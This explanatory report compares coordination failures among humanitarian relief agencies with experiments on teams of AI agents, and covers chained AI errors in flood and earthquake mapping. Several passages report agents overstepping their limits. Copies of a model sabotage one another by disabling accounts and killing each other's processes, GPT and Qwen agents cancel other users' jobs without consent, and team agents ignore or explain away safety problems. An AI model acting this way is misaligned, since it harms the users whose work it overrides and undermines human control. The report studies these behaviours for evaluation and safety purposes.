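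WFP spent about 1% of its resources in Ukraine on coordination and common services. Through the logistics cluster, it offered shared storage in four cities and organised convoys to dangerous areas. More than 20 organisations joined the convoys. Most were NGOs, though people interviewed for an evaluation thought that UN agencies used the convoys more. According to WFP's own reports, 87% of users were satisfied with the logistics service in 2023 and 99% with the telecommunications service. The evaluators credited early funding and stable staffing for these results.

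WFP also planned to make cash payments on behalf of other agencies, but none used the service. This may be because agencies that gave cash already had ways to pay people, whereas few could run their own armoured convoys. For Aceh, the tsunami evaluators suggested another kind of common service, in which agencies would agree on terms for procurement, hiring and rents. This would have required more restraint, since any agency could gain by paying a good driver slightly more than the agreed rate.

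### Two registers in one winter

The mechanisms that worked best gave an agency something it wanted when it had to act anyway. Agencies got a checked list from the register just before payday, and a safer journey from a convoy when their supplies were ready to leave. Coordinators request information for activity maps when it suits them, and the agency may get little in return. If this explains the difference, even a popular register should fail when agencies get the checked list too late.

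In the winter of 2024–25, agencies in Ukraine gave people firewood, briquettes and cash for heating. They recorded most cash aid in the Building Blocks register. The shelter cluster was also testing its own register, RAIS+, which covered goods and vouchers as well as cash. The two registers did not exchange data, so one agency could deliver firewood to a family while another gave the same family cash to buy it, and neither register would show both.

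Agencies often uploaded their lists to RAIS+ only after they had begun handing out aid. Shelter Cluster reports that the system was good at finding overlaps between different kinds of aid once it had the data. By then, it was too late to prevent some of them. Local coordinators had to compare lists by hand and arrange for agencies to share information case by case, which required much of the discussion that a register is supposed to make unnecessary.

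As a rough illustration, suppose agencies divide their lists evenly between two registers that don't exchange data. Two lists that name the same family will be in the same register only half the time. Even then, the register catches the overlap only if the first agency has uploaded its list and the second checks before it distributes. If each agency does its part 70% of the time, independently of the other, both do so 49% of the time. With these faults combined, the two registers would catch only about a quarter of the overlaps.

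The timing explanation passes this test but is incomplete. Agencies had the same reason to avoid overlaps as in 2022, and many had used Building Blocks for years, but they also needed a register that covered every form of aid a family might receive. WFP's evaluators had found a similar gap in 2024, when nobody was checking cash for food against multipurpose cash. Agencies found more overlaps where they extended the checks. The Ukraine Cash Working Group reports that the checks have covered five other kinds of cash and voucher aid since 2024, saving an estimated US$23 million.

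A single register would not have solved every problem that winter. Government subsidies were recorded in separate systems, so agencies had to rely on what people told them about those subsidies. Some people moved from the border to a nearby community, registered there as displaced, and went home after receiving aid. Members of the same household also applied to different agencies for the same fuel, more than two years after Tonea and Palacios had recommended checking every adult. Some agencies responded by collecting the tax numbers of all adults in a household.

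OCHA's *Ukraine Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan 2026* says that agencies will use the overlap-checking system endorsed by the clusters' joint coordination group and follow common procedures. To prevent another winter like that one, they will also have to upload their lists before the first delivery.

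## What has helped AI agents coordinate?

Researchers can give AI agents the same job many times and change only how the agents work together, which is impossible with a real disaster. The evidence on agents is therefore better controlled than the evidence on relief, though it covers much less realistic situations. The table pairs six mechanisms with their nearest relief counterparts.

| Mechanism for agents | Relief counterpart | Evidence from relief | Evidence from AI agents |
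|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner that assigns work | Lead agency | Weak: evaluators judged the benefit to be small | Mixed: large gains in some controlled tests, none in others |
| Claim or lock on each task | Telling coordinators which settlements an agency will help | Weak: coordinators' own accounts | Moderate: large teams succeeded with it, but without a comparison group |
| Shared register | Checking payment lists in Ukraine | Fairly strong: counted savings, but no comparison group | Moderate: one project failed until it had one |
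| Fixed message formats | Standard forms for reporting activities | Weak | Very weak: no direct test |
| Rewards for sharing | Pooled funds that pay for agreed priorities | Weak | Moderate: one controlled experiment, on models from 2025 |
| Joint testing before deployment | Classifying rescue and medical teams | Weak | Weak: tests expose failures, but may not prevent them |

### Five ways to organise the same agents

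One team of agents may beat another only because it had more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to rule this out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They kept the model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and basic prompt the same, and changed only how the agents divided and combined their work.

The agents estimated the probability of "yes" for 100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. All the questions had been settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents couldn't search the web. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov graded them with the Brier score, which is the average of

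(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Organisation | How it works | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One agent researches, the next analyses, and the last forecasts | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent answers | Three agents answer separately, and software averages their answers | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
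| Planner and specialists | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines what they return | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three agents read one another's answers and revise their own | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise until their answers nearly match, for up to three rounds | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

The Brier score equals the questions' own uncertainty plus calibration error minus discrimination. Calibration error is high when events that an agent calls 70% likely happen much more or less often than that. Discrimination is high when an agent gives clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. For the pipeline, this is 0.249 + 0.013 − 0.109 = 0.153.

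Making the agents agree seems to have hurt their answers most. Nearly three quarters of the gap between consensus and independent answers comes from lower discrimination, which suggests that the agents gave up useful differences as they talked. But none of the ten differences between pairs of organisations was statistically significant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm the gaps between consensus and the others, if they are real.

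The planner cost three times as much as independent answers and was no more accurate. On the 94 questions that all five organisations completed, their scores differed by 0.0002. None of the five beat the market price, which scored 0.152.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published five predictions in advance and count three as upheld, which is generous. They expected consensus to have a very low calibration error around the point where the agents agreed, but it had the highest error of the five setups. They also expected the planner to improve calibration, and it didn't.

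The experiment is more informative about group judgement than about dividing up work, because an agent can answer a forecasting question alone. A planner is more useful when agents compete for a scarce resource.

### When a lead helps

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that each served a different user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of computing jobs, and the agents shared one overnight budget that was too small to run all the jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result.

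A single agent serving all the users reached 64% with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Separate agents reached 30% and 12% when they could message one another, and 7% and 2% when they couldn't. Many agents did nothing, and as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was meant to get the most value from the budget. This improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone, though teams of sixteen did not. This is encouraging because a lead agency in relief work also has to advise organisations it can't command. But the agents' users had not told them to ignore the lead, as an NGO's board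 might tell its staff to do.

Knowing how tasks are ranked may help agents more than having a leader. In another setting, four agents each tried to get a software fix into a release that didn't have time for all four. Teams achieved 81% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for a single agent. When every agent knew the release manager's ranking of the fixes and a lead dropped the last one, teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the ranking did about as well without a lead. In Haiti, nobody had the power to set priorities, and a published ranking would have helped only if agencies had been willing to follow it.

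In other experiments, a lead agent has made little difference. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some swarms had assigned roles, and others had a "CEO" agent that gave out the work. All the games were bad. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two recent models on coding tasks, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams with a lead cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and their scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons. Lin's *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) found that at most one of six multi-agent designs beat a single agent with the same tools, though all ran on the much older GPT-4.1.

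There is better evidence for giving one agent responsibility for a neglected task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting proposals and two software projects, one of which was a system for triaging patients with sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a written safety specification. Having agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not. These results support the forecast that tasks outside every agent's instructions will go undone, and suggest that making one agent responsible for such a task works better than adding more discussion.

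### Claims on tasks

A lock lets an agent claim a task without asking a planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software Git accepted one claim and forced the other agent to choose a different task. The three Gemini agents that claimed the same subtask in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment also had a shared list, but nothing rejected the later claims.

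Such clashes are common even when there is plenty to do. If 16 agents each picked at random from 100 open tasks, the chance that they all picked different ones would be

(100/100) × (99/100) × … × (85/100)

or 28%. Agents running on the same model don't pick at random, which makes clashes likelier. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with exactly the same name, Anthropic reports. When another group had to make something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another. This supports the forecast that similar agents will choose the same tasks, but agents from different developers may vary more.

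Locks stopped helping when Carlini's agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, the agents had worked on hundreds of separate tests, but the kernel was one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a reliable, established compiler. For each attempt, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the few files that the agents' compiler had handled. Each agent had a different set of these files, so they found different bugs.

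After two weeks and just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux. Carlini didn't run the same project without locks, so it's uncertain how much they helped. But the trouble with the kernel shows that locks help only after someone has divided the work into parts that agents can claim.

### Shared registers

A good shared record can replace some discussion. In Paliskara and colleagues' third setting, a fully booked clinic, 17 to 52 callers each had their own agent. The agents shared a calendar and patient notes, and had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. For four of the five models, teams that couldn't send messages did as well as or better than teams that could. With Opus 5, teams without messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with them. In the computing-budget setting, which had no such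 notes, teams without messages achieved almost nothing. The two settings differ in other ways, so the notes may not explain the whole contrast.

The benefit of a shared forum is less clear. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and discuss their findings on a forum. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. However, the separate agents had been told to look in the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so together they found more than either did alone.

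### Message formats, enforced rules and rewards

Of the six mechanisms, fixed message formats have the least evidence. The closest test concerns whether agents read their messages before acting. In Paliskara and colleagues' last setting, agents acting for 4 to 16 people shared a group order, such as a meal with a spending limit. One person had a particular request, and any agent could complete the order.

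Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that completed the order (94% to 99% of the time). But that agent had seen it only 47% to 67% of the time, because it often acted before the message reached its context. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had seen it, and 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

Paliskara and colleagues reran the orders that had gone wrong. With no changes, 45.5% succeeded on the second attempt with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead complete the order made almost no difference. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the success rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. Late uploads caused a similar problem with the second register in Ukraine.

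In the clinic, clear instructions were enough to raise success from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Agents had to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else, and make the booking before ending the call. Both results were better than those of a single agent without these instructions. But the instructions described almost exactly what the researchers were scoring, and whoever writes the rules for a real clinic may not know in advance which mistake the agents will make.

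Rewarding agents for sharing can help when they hold information back. In Yadav and colleagues' game, a sharing bonus helped but did not fully solve the problem.

### Testing agents together

Agents that do well alone can fail as a group, so testing them one at a time isn't enough. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favored the worse option, while the facts favoring the better one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time with most models, but about 85% of the time with Mythos 5.

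In a harsher test, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without at first knowing about the others. The agents soon sabotaged one another by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Testing any of these agents alone would have shown how well it could rewrite a program, but not how it handled conflict with other agents.

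Such tests are still rare and expensive. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that current evaluations fail to measure how agents behave together. Running all 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' public scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Tests can expose weaknesses in both rescue teams and AI agents, but nobody has shown how much less often those that pass go wrong in practice.

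### Teams of dozens, and of a thousand

The largest successes have come in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Their proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

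The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. It worked as a shared register:

1. An agent split a hard statement into smaller ones and added them to the register.
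2. Other agents asked which unproved statements were ready to work on.
3. Each agent wrote its proof in a separate file, so agents could work at the same time without overwriting one another.
4. A plain-language description of each statement helped agents find and reuse what others had done.

The researcher in charge occasionally told the agents what to do first. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the substantive code in the final proof.

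The register didn't have to be designed for mathematics. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One lead agent divided up the work for 999 helpers, and the agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The database could handle changes from many agents at once, which a shared list can't always do.

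Most of the problems this time came from the hardware. Agents sharing one machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to be stopped or restarted. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this. The final run also used a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so its speed is not a fair measure of what the extra agents added.

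The startup Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) puts the number of smaller tasks at about 380.

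One of the published arguments the plan relied on was wrong. Huxiu reports that the agents found the faulty step while checking the proof, and that a new theorem, developed with two specialists, filled the gap. In relief work, a plan based on a bad map may go uncorrected until someone reaches a village missing from the map.

All these projects had one owner and an automatic check of results. The owner could replace the platform, restart the agents or rewrite their instructions when something went wrong. The check mattered just as much. If each of the 29,500 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 30 would be wrong on average, and any of them might invalidate the final result. Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, so an agent can build on another agent's work without trusting it. Carlini's tests similarly checked the compiler, though he warned that agents would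 solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. The swarms that built the fantasy game had no comparable test of its quality.

Disaster relief has neither advantage, because nobody owns all the agencies and no program can check whether a clinic is in the right village or a family has received its blankets. The payment register in Ukraine is the nearest equivalent, but it could only compare lists that agencies had chosen to upload.

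### What carries over when owners differ

Some mechanisms still work if whoever runs the shared environment enforces them. A food-ordering site can block an order until the agent placing it has read its messages, without seeing anyone's private instructions. A code repository can likewise reject a second claim on a task. The clinic instructions are harder to transfer because every owner would have to adopt them.

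Prove2Me has helped AI agents coordinate in a limited case. Anthropic researchers used the platform with three personal subscriptions to prove in Lean that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Their agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. But the researchers were colleagues who wanted the same result, and Lean checked everything.

A lead is harder to share when agents have different owners, because what is best for the group may be bad for one owner. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but a user whose job was cancelled would probably not consider that good coordination.

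Reid and colleagues propose controls for organisations whose agents work under a common framework. Four of these can be illustrated with their example of the coffee order whose quantity and date two agents read differently:

- **A shared vocabulary** would define the unit of quantity and the order of day and month.
- **Enforced message formats** would reject an order that left out the unit or wrote the date another way.
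- **Joint evaluation exercises** would send trial orders between the two systems, so that someone could compare what each side understood before any coffee moved.
- **Dispute clauses** would settle in advance who pays if the wrong delivery arrives anyway.

These controls are sensible, but there is still little evidence that they help across organisations. They also depend on each side knowing whose agent it is dealing with. Carlini set up every machine in his project, so only his own agents could claim a task. On an open network, one company could start 1,000 agents under different names and claim every task. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that still need to be filled.

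Communication standards are further along. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different developers describe what they can do and send one another tasks. More than 50 companies supported it at launch, and in June 2025 Google handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

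Wide adoption of a standard shows that companies find it useful or don't want to be left out, but not that their agents coordinate better. Paliskara and colleagues' agents managed their computing jobs through the Model Context Protocol, and the Opus 5 teams still achieved only 30% of the possible value. In the group orders, agents received messages but acted without reading them. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave their agents a directory of who could do what, yet the lead agent often contacted nobody. To find out whether a standard helps, researchers would have to compare how agents from different organisations perform the same joint task with and without it.

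## What can go wrong when several organisations' AI systems serve one relief operation?

Relief organisations now use AI themselves, and one organisation's output often becomes another's input. *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* (2022), a paper by researchers from the UN and elsewhere, uses the example of a flood to explain how a chain of such systems could fail even if every organisation had checked its own part.

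### A flood map and a wrong turn

The chain has four stages:

1. An outside company supplies satellite images automatically. It may use AI to choose images with few clouds.
2. An image analyst uses AI to mark the flooded areas, and passes on a flood map.
3. A planning team feeds the map into another model, which estimates where the worst-affected people are. The team then plans a route to them.
4. A response team follows the route to deliver aid. It also has a copy of the flood map.

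Information also travels back up the chain. People in the flooded area may tell the response team that it is in the wrong place or that there is a better road. The team can pass this on to the planners, or directly to the analyst if it thinks the map is wrong. The researchers thought the analyst was unlikely to send anything back to the image company.

Suppose an analyst's flood map correctly shows a road as dry, but the planners' model sends a relief team's heavy truck over a bridge that can't carry it. The team turns back and tells the analyst that the road is impassable and the map is wrong. The analyst assumes the mapping model missed some flooding, and retrains it with that stretch of road labelled as water. The model now marks similar dry ground as flooded, so the next map is missing several good roads and the planners send the team on a long, unnecessary detour. If the team blames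 the planners for the detour, the planners will adjust their own model to correct an error in the map, still without knowing about the bridge.

This kind of mistake could be common. Suppose the map and the route are each right 95% of the time, independently of each other. At least one is wrong 9.75% of the time, and in 49% of those cases only the route is wrong. A team that always blamed the map would send about half its complaints to an analyst whose map was correct.

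The damage depends on what the analyst does next. A complaint does no harm if the analyst checks it against the original image or files it away until the flood is over.

### Four stages that are each 95% right

Errors can also add up without any feedback. If each of the four stages correctly handles what it receives 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right

0.95⁴ = 0.81

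or 81% of the time. Nearly one delivery in five would involve an error somewhere. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right 98.7% of the time.

Some of these errors would be harmless. If the map wrongly shows an empty field as flooded, the route may stay the same, and a driver who sees water across the road will stop even if the planned route goes through it. The share of successful deliveries could therefore be higher than 81%, which counts only the chains without any error.

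It is also doubtful that errors at different stages are independent, because the same conditions can affect several stages at once. In a storm, clouds hide the ground, water levels change by the hour and roads close without warning. Suppose one day in ten is like this, and each stage is right 99% of the time on ordinary days but only 59% on storm days. Each stage still averages 95%, and the whole chain is right 88% of the time, which is higher than if errors were independent. But on storm days, when people most need help, the chain is right only 12% of the time.

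Shared data and models have a similar effect. In *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, Utkar (2026) acknowledges that the areas with the weakest data were in several cases also among the most vulnerable, and that missing data sometimes made their risk look lower than it was. Utkar works for Omdena, a company involved in such projects. If several organisations' models used the same incomplete data, they might all overlook the same district.

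Shared errors do even more harm when organisations use one system to check another. If three maps are each wrong about 5% of buildings, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on average for one building in 8,000. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong for one in 20.

### Why every organisation can pass its own review

When an organisation reviews risk, it usually examines one system and takes that system's inputs as given. The analyst's review might test the flood model on past floods, and the planners' review might test whether their routes are good when the map is accurate. Both systems could pass, but neither review would test what happens when complaints about the routes reach the analyst as corrections to the map.

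It would be hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards, because the planners used the best information they had, the image company supplied an image, and the response team followed its route. The researchers compare this with privacy reviews, which had to change because protecting each person's data doesn't necessarily protect a group. For example, a map without names can still show where a persecuted minority lives.

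Many organisations may have no review to pass. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses, in which only 23% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The figure was 39% in UN agencies, 31% in international NGOs and 13% in local organisations. Respondents volunteered, so the figures may not represent the whole sector.

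### What relief organisations use now

Most AI in relief work helps staff with office tasks. In the same survey, 95% of respondents had used AI for work, mainly for writing, research and translation. Of those using it, 68% relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Fewer than 10% used it for tasks such as forecasting or analysing satellite images. About 30% said they used AI agents, but the published results don't show what those agents did or whether a person approved each action. Only 9% said AI was widely integrated in their organisation.

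UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, says its assistant SHAPE searches internal documents and helped staff draft a strategy for Bangladesh. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes another UNHCR assistant, which helps refugees' lawyers find out what rights their clients have in a particular country, and a UN project that uses anonymised mobile phone data to detect where people are fleeing.

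Mistakes have more direct consequences when a system advises people in a crisis. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large NGO, spent six months testing an assistant that drafts answers to questions from refugees and others in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Annan, who leads research at the IRC, reports in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (2026) that the share of answers meeting the IRC's standards rose from 52% to 77%. Because almost a quarter still failed, a person reviewed every response, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model.

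The International Rescue Committee has since relaxed this in places. It says it has piloted agents in eight countries, and that in some settings they deal directly with users. Its teaching assistant, aprendIA, answers teachers in north-east Nigeria through messaging apps. These systems can give bad advice without anyone approving it first, but they don't send out trucks or decide which village gets food.

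The vehicles also still have human drivers. WFP plans to test an amphibious truck in Uganda in 2028 that a person will steer from a control room. The engineer coordinating the project told AFP that full autonomy was possible but that no algorithm could safely handle a hungry crowd surrounding a truck. In the documented cases, AI systems give information and advice, sometimes without review, and people decide where aid goes.

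### Venezuela, June 2026

Several organisations' AI systems have already served the same relief operation. On 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela about 40 seconds apart. UN-SPIDER, a UN programme that connects satellite operators with relief organisations, obtained about 120 images for the response, according to its *Supporting the International Response*.

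One chain closely resembled the flood example. Microsoft produced damage maps with a tool called HASTE, OCHA circulated the analysis, and the charities Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used it to decide which areas to help first, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). For each disaster, a person labels examples of damage, trains a model on them and reviews the results. This makes the tool adaptable, but it also lets a wrong label go straight into the next model.

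Another chain of information led to the government. *The Power of Data* (2026), by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), reports that the agency used satellite images, AI and engineering models to estimate the damage, and that the results helped determine which municipalities had priority and where engineers went. On 29 June UNDP estimated 1.2 million tonnes of rubble. By mid-July, after field checks and with better images, it had raised the estimate to 2.1 million. Anyone who had planned trucks and dump sites around the early figure would have provided for little more than half the rubble. UNDP had warned from the start that its estimates needed checking on the ground.

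Counts of damaged buildings differed even more. The official count comes from Cooper in the *Island Times*, the NASA estimate from Bernama's *Venezuela Earthquakes May Have Damaged Nearly 59,000 Buildings*, and the European one from EU Space's *Image of the day* (2026). The remaining figures are from *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, a dataset by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity that makes open maps.

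| Who counted | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan government | Areas hit by the earthquakes | At least 855 buildings damaged and 189 collapsed |
| Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team | Six towns and cities | 821 destroyed, 2,839 with major damage and 18,409 with minor damage |
| Researchers whose estimate NASA published | The whole affected region | About 58,870 likely damaged or destroyed |
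| The EU's Copernicus emergency mapping service | Part of the town of Caraballeda | 890 structures affected |

The highest total is more than 50 times the government's, but the two measure different things. The NASA estimate, which the researchers called preliminary, came from radar data showing sudden changes in the ground surface that were consistent with damage. The difference would greatly affect the plans produced by a model that was given one of these figures without a description of what it measured. Similarly, two agents can process the same order but interpret its date differently.

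A finding of no damage can be even more misleading. The radar product in the mapping charity's dataset detected no damage in Caracas, where the charity's own AI marked 246 buildings as destroyed. The charity warns that much of the damage there is inside buildings or in weak lower floors, so images from above miss it. UN-SPIDER reports that an apparent low-damage area in central Valencia might conceal severe damage, because of how radar behaves over rubble. An organisation that received the map without the warning could easily read "none detected" as "safe".

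### How independent were the checks?

The mapping charity combined up to three AI sources and was more confident where they agreed, which is sensible if the sources make different mistakes. But its radar source came from Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who also produced the estimate that NASA published, using data from the same kind of satellite. Anyone who treated the radar source and the NASA estimate as independent confirmations would probably be counting much the same evidence twice.

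Sharma reports in *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* that 600 volunteers also checked images of the areas the AI had flagged, in four days. Several volunteers saw each area and marked it "damaged" or "not sure". If more than half chose "damaged", the charity treated the damage as confirmed, according to Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas*. Sharma, who presented the charity's work, cautions that several people can be wrong together. They were looking at the same image, so a shadow could mislead all of them.

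The volunteers also checked only areas that an AI source had flagged, so they could catch false alarms but not damage that all the sources had missed. When the charity updated its dataset on 2 July, eight days after the earthquakes, it had finished human checks in only one of the first five areas. Responders who needed a map sooner had to use an unchecked one.

### Has a chain like this failed?

There seems to be no published case of one relief organisation's AI system causing another's to fail, or of a misdirected correction making a good model worse. The flood example is a scenario that researchers reasoned out, not a report of an actual incident.

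The nearest real cases are milder. Newsday (2025) reports that after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, clouds over Mandalay at first prevented Microsoft's software from assessing the damage. This fault occurred at the first stage, but it was obvious and so unlikely to mislead anyone. In Venezuela, the estimates disagreed and some changed, but there is no evidence that an error in one system spread to another.

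The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. A team that took a wrong road because of a misdirected correction would probably blame the road or the map, and finding the real cause would require records from at least three organisations. But people still handle most of the steps between these systems, and some of them will notice a strange result. Organisations that let agents pass maps and corrections to one another would lose that check unless they replaced it.

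### An owner, a rehearsal and a record

*Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* proposes that someone should be responsible for the whole network, even without controlling every part of it. The Venezuela response partly did this by setting up a subgroup, under an OCHA-led analysis team, for the many organisations analysing satellite images. Such a group can keep track of who is making which map, but in the flood example it would cover only the first two stages. Without authority, whoever is responsible for the network would also struggle, as a cluster's lead agency does, to get others to do burdensome work.

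However, the owner wouldn't need authority for its most useful job, which would be to receive every field report and work out which system was at fault before anyone changed a model. This would take time, so the owner might have to concentrate on reports that would lead to a correction.

The researchers also recommend stress tests of the whole chain. Organisations could put a deliberate error into a practice map and see whether anyone notices and who receives the complaint. Such a joint evaluation exercise, of the kind proposed for AI agents, would reveal problems that separate reviews can't. But a test covers only the systems that take part. It would be more practical to rehearse between disasters, with the organisations that turn up at most of them, than to test a new chain during an emergency, when data can change within days. In Venezuela, the mapping charity published a first version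 of its dataset on 28 June and a revised one four days later.

Keeping records of data sources and model versions is the cheapest of the three proposals, and relief organisations already do some of it. For each area that volunteers checked in Venezuela, the mapping charity's file records which AI source flagged it, how the volunteers voted and which image they saw. Someone who visits a street flagged as damaged and finds it intact can therefore tell which model needs correcting.

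In the flood example, the record would have to continue through the route plan to the response team, so that a complaint about a delivery could be traced back through every stage. The team would also need to report what it saw, such as a bridge that can't carry its truck, and leave the diagnosis to someone with the full record, who could trace the problem to the planners' model. If the team reported instead that the map was wrong, the analyst would introduce errors into an accurate map.

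## How far can relief agencies predict the behaviour of AI agents?

Nobody has yet watched dozens of organisations' AI agents handle a real emergency together, so any forecast of how they would behave has to draw on something else. Forecasts based on relief agencies depend on three premises:

1. Relief agencies fail to coordinate mainly because of their structure, with separate principals, partial views and no common superior.
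2. Independently developed AI agents are in the same position.
3. Nothing else about AI agents prevents the failures.

If all three premises are true, AI agents will fail in the same ways as relief agencies. But a premise can hold for duplication and not for withholding, so each failure has to be judged separately.

### Structure or staff?

The same weaknesses have recurred since the 1980s with different staff, budgets and disasters, which supports the first premise. A mathematical argument also supports it for duplication. Responders who choose sites without knowing where others are going will crowd some sites and miss others, however capable they are.

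But the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition also blamed the quality of staff and their high turnover, which it saw as the main challenge for leadership. It found that frequent changes of senior UN coordinators undermined trust. Some of this was structural, since OCHA had only short-term funding for many posts. Still, better staff could have reduced the failures without any change in who answered to whom. AI agents don't leave for other jobs, but a new copy of an agent may know only what the previous copy wrote down.

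The first premise is weakest in the case of withholding. Every model in the free-sharing game faced the same rules, yet some answered requests and others didn't, so structure alone can't have decided whether they shared.

### Which agents are in the same position?

Few of today's commercial agents work like relief agencies, which are run separately and each see only part of the situation. Reid and colleagues found that some customer-service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the whole original request. The agents in such a system have the same owner, and none has to work from only part of the request.

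Most experiments on teams of agents also lack rival owners, because they use copies of one model working for one group of researchers. Rivalry between owners therefore can't explain why these agents overwrite each other's files, and adding it is unlikely to help. The teams' successes, such as writing mathematical proofs, are weaker evidence about agents whose owners disagree.

The second premise is most plausible for agents that meet on the open internet. It is less plausible on a shared platform, whose owner can make the software reject a second claim on a task. No one in Aceh had such an easy way to stop a second agency from building in the same village.

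### What sets agents apart

The third premise faces the most objections. Agents have no careers or donors, and they can exchange messages in seconds. Developers can copy and retrain them, and owners can read their logs.

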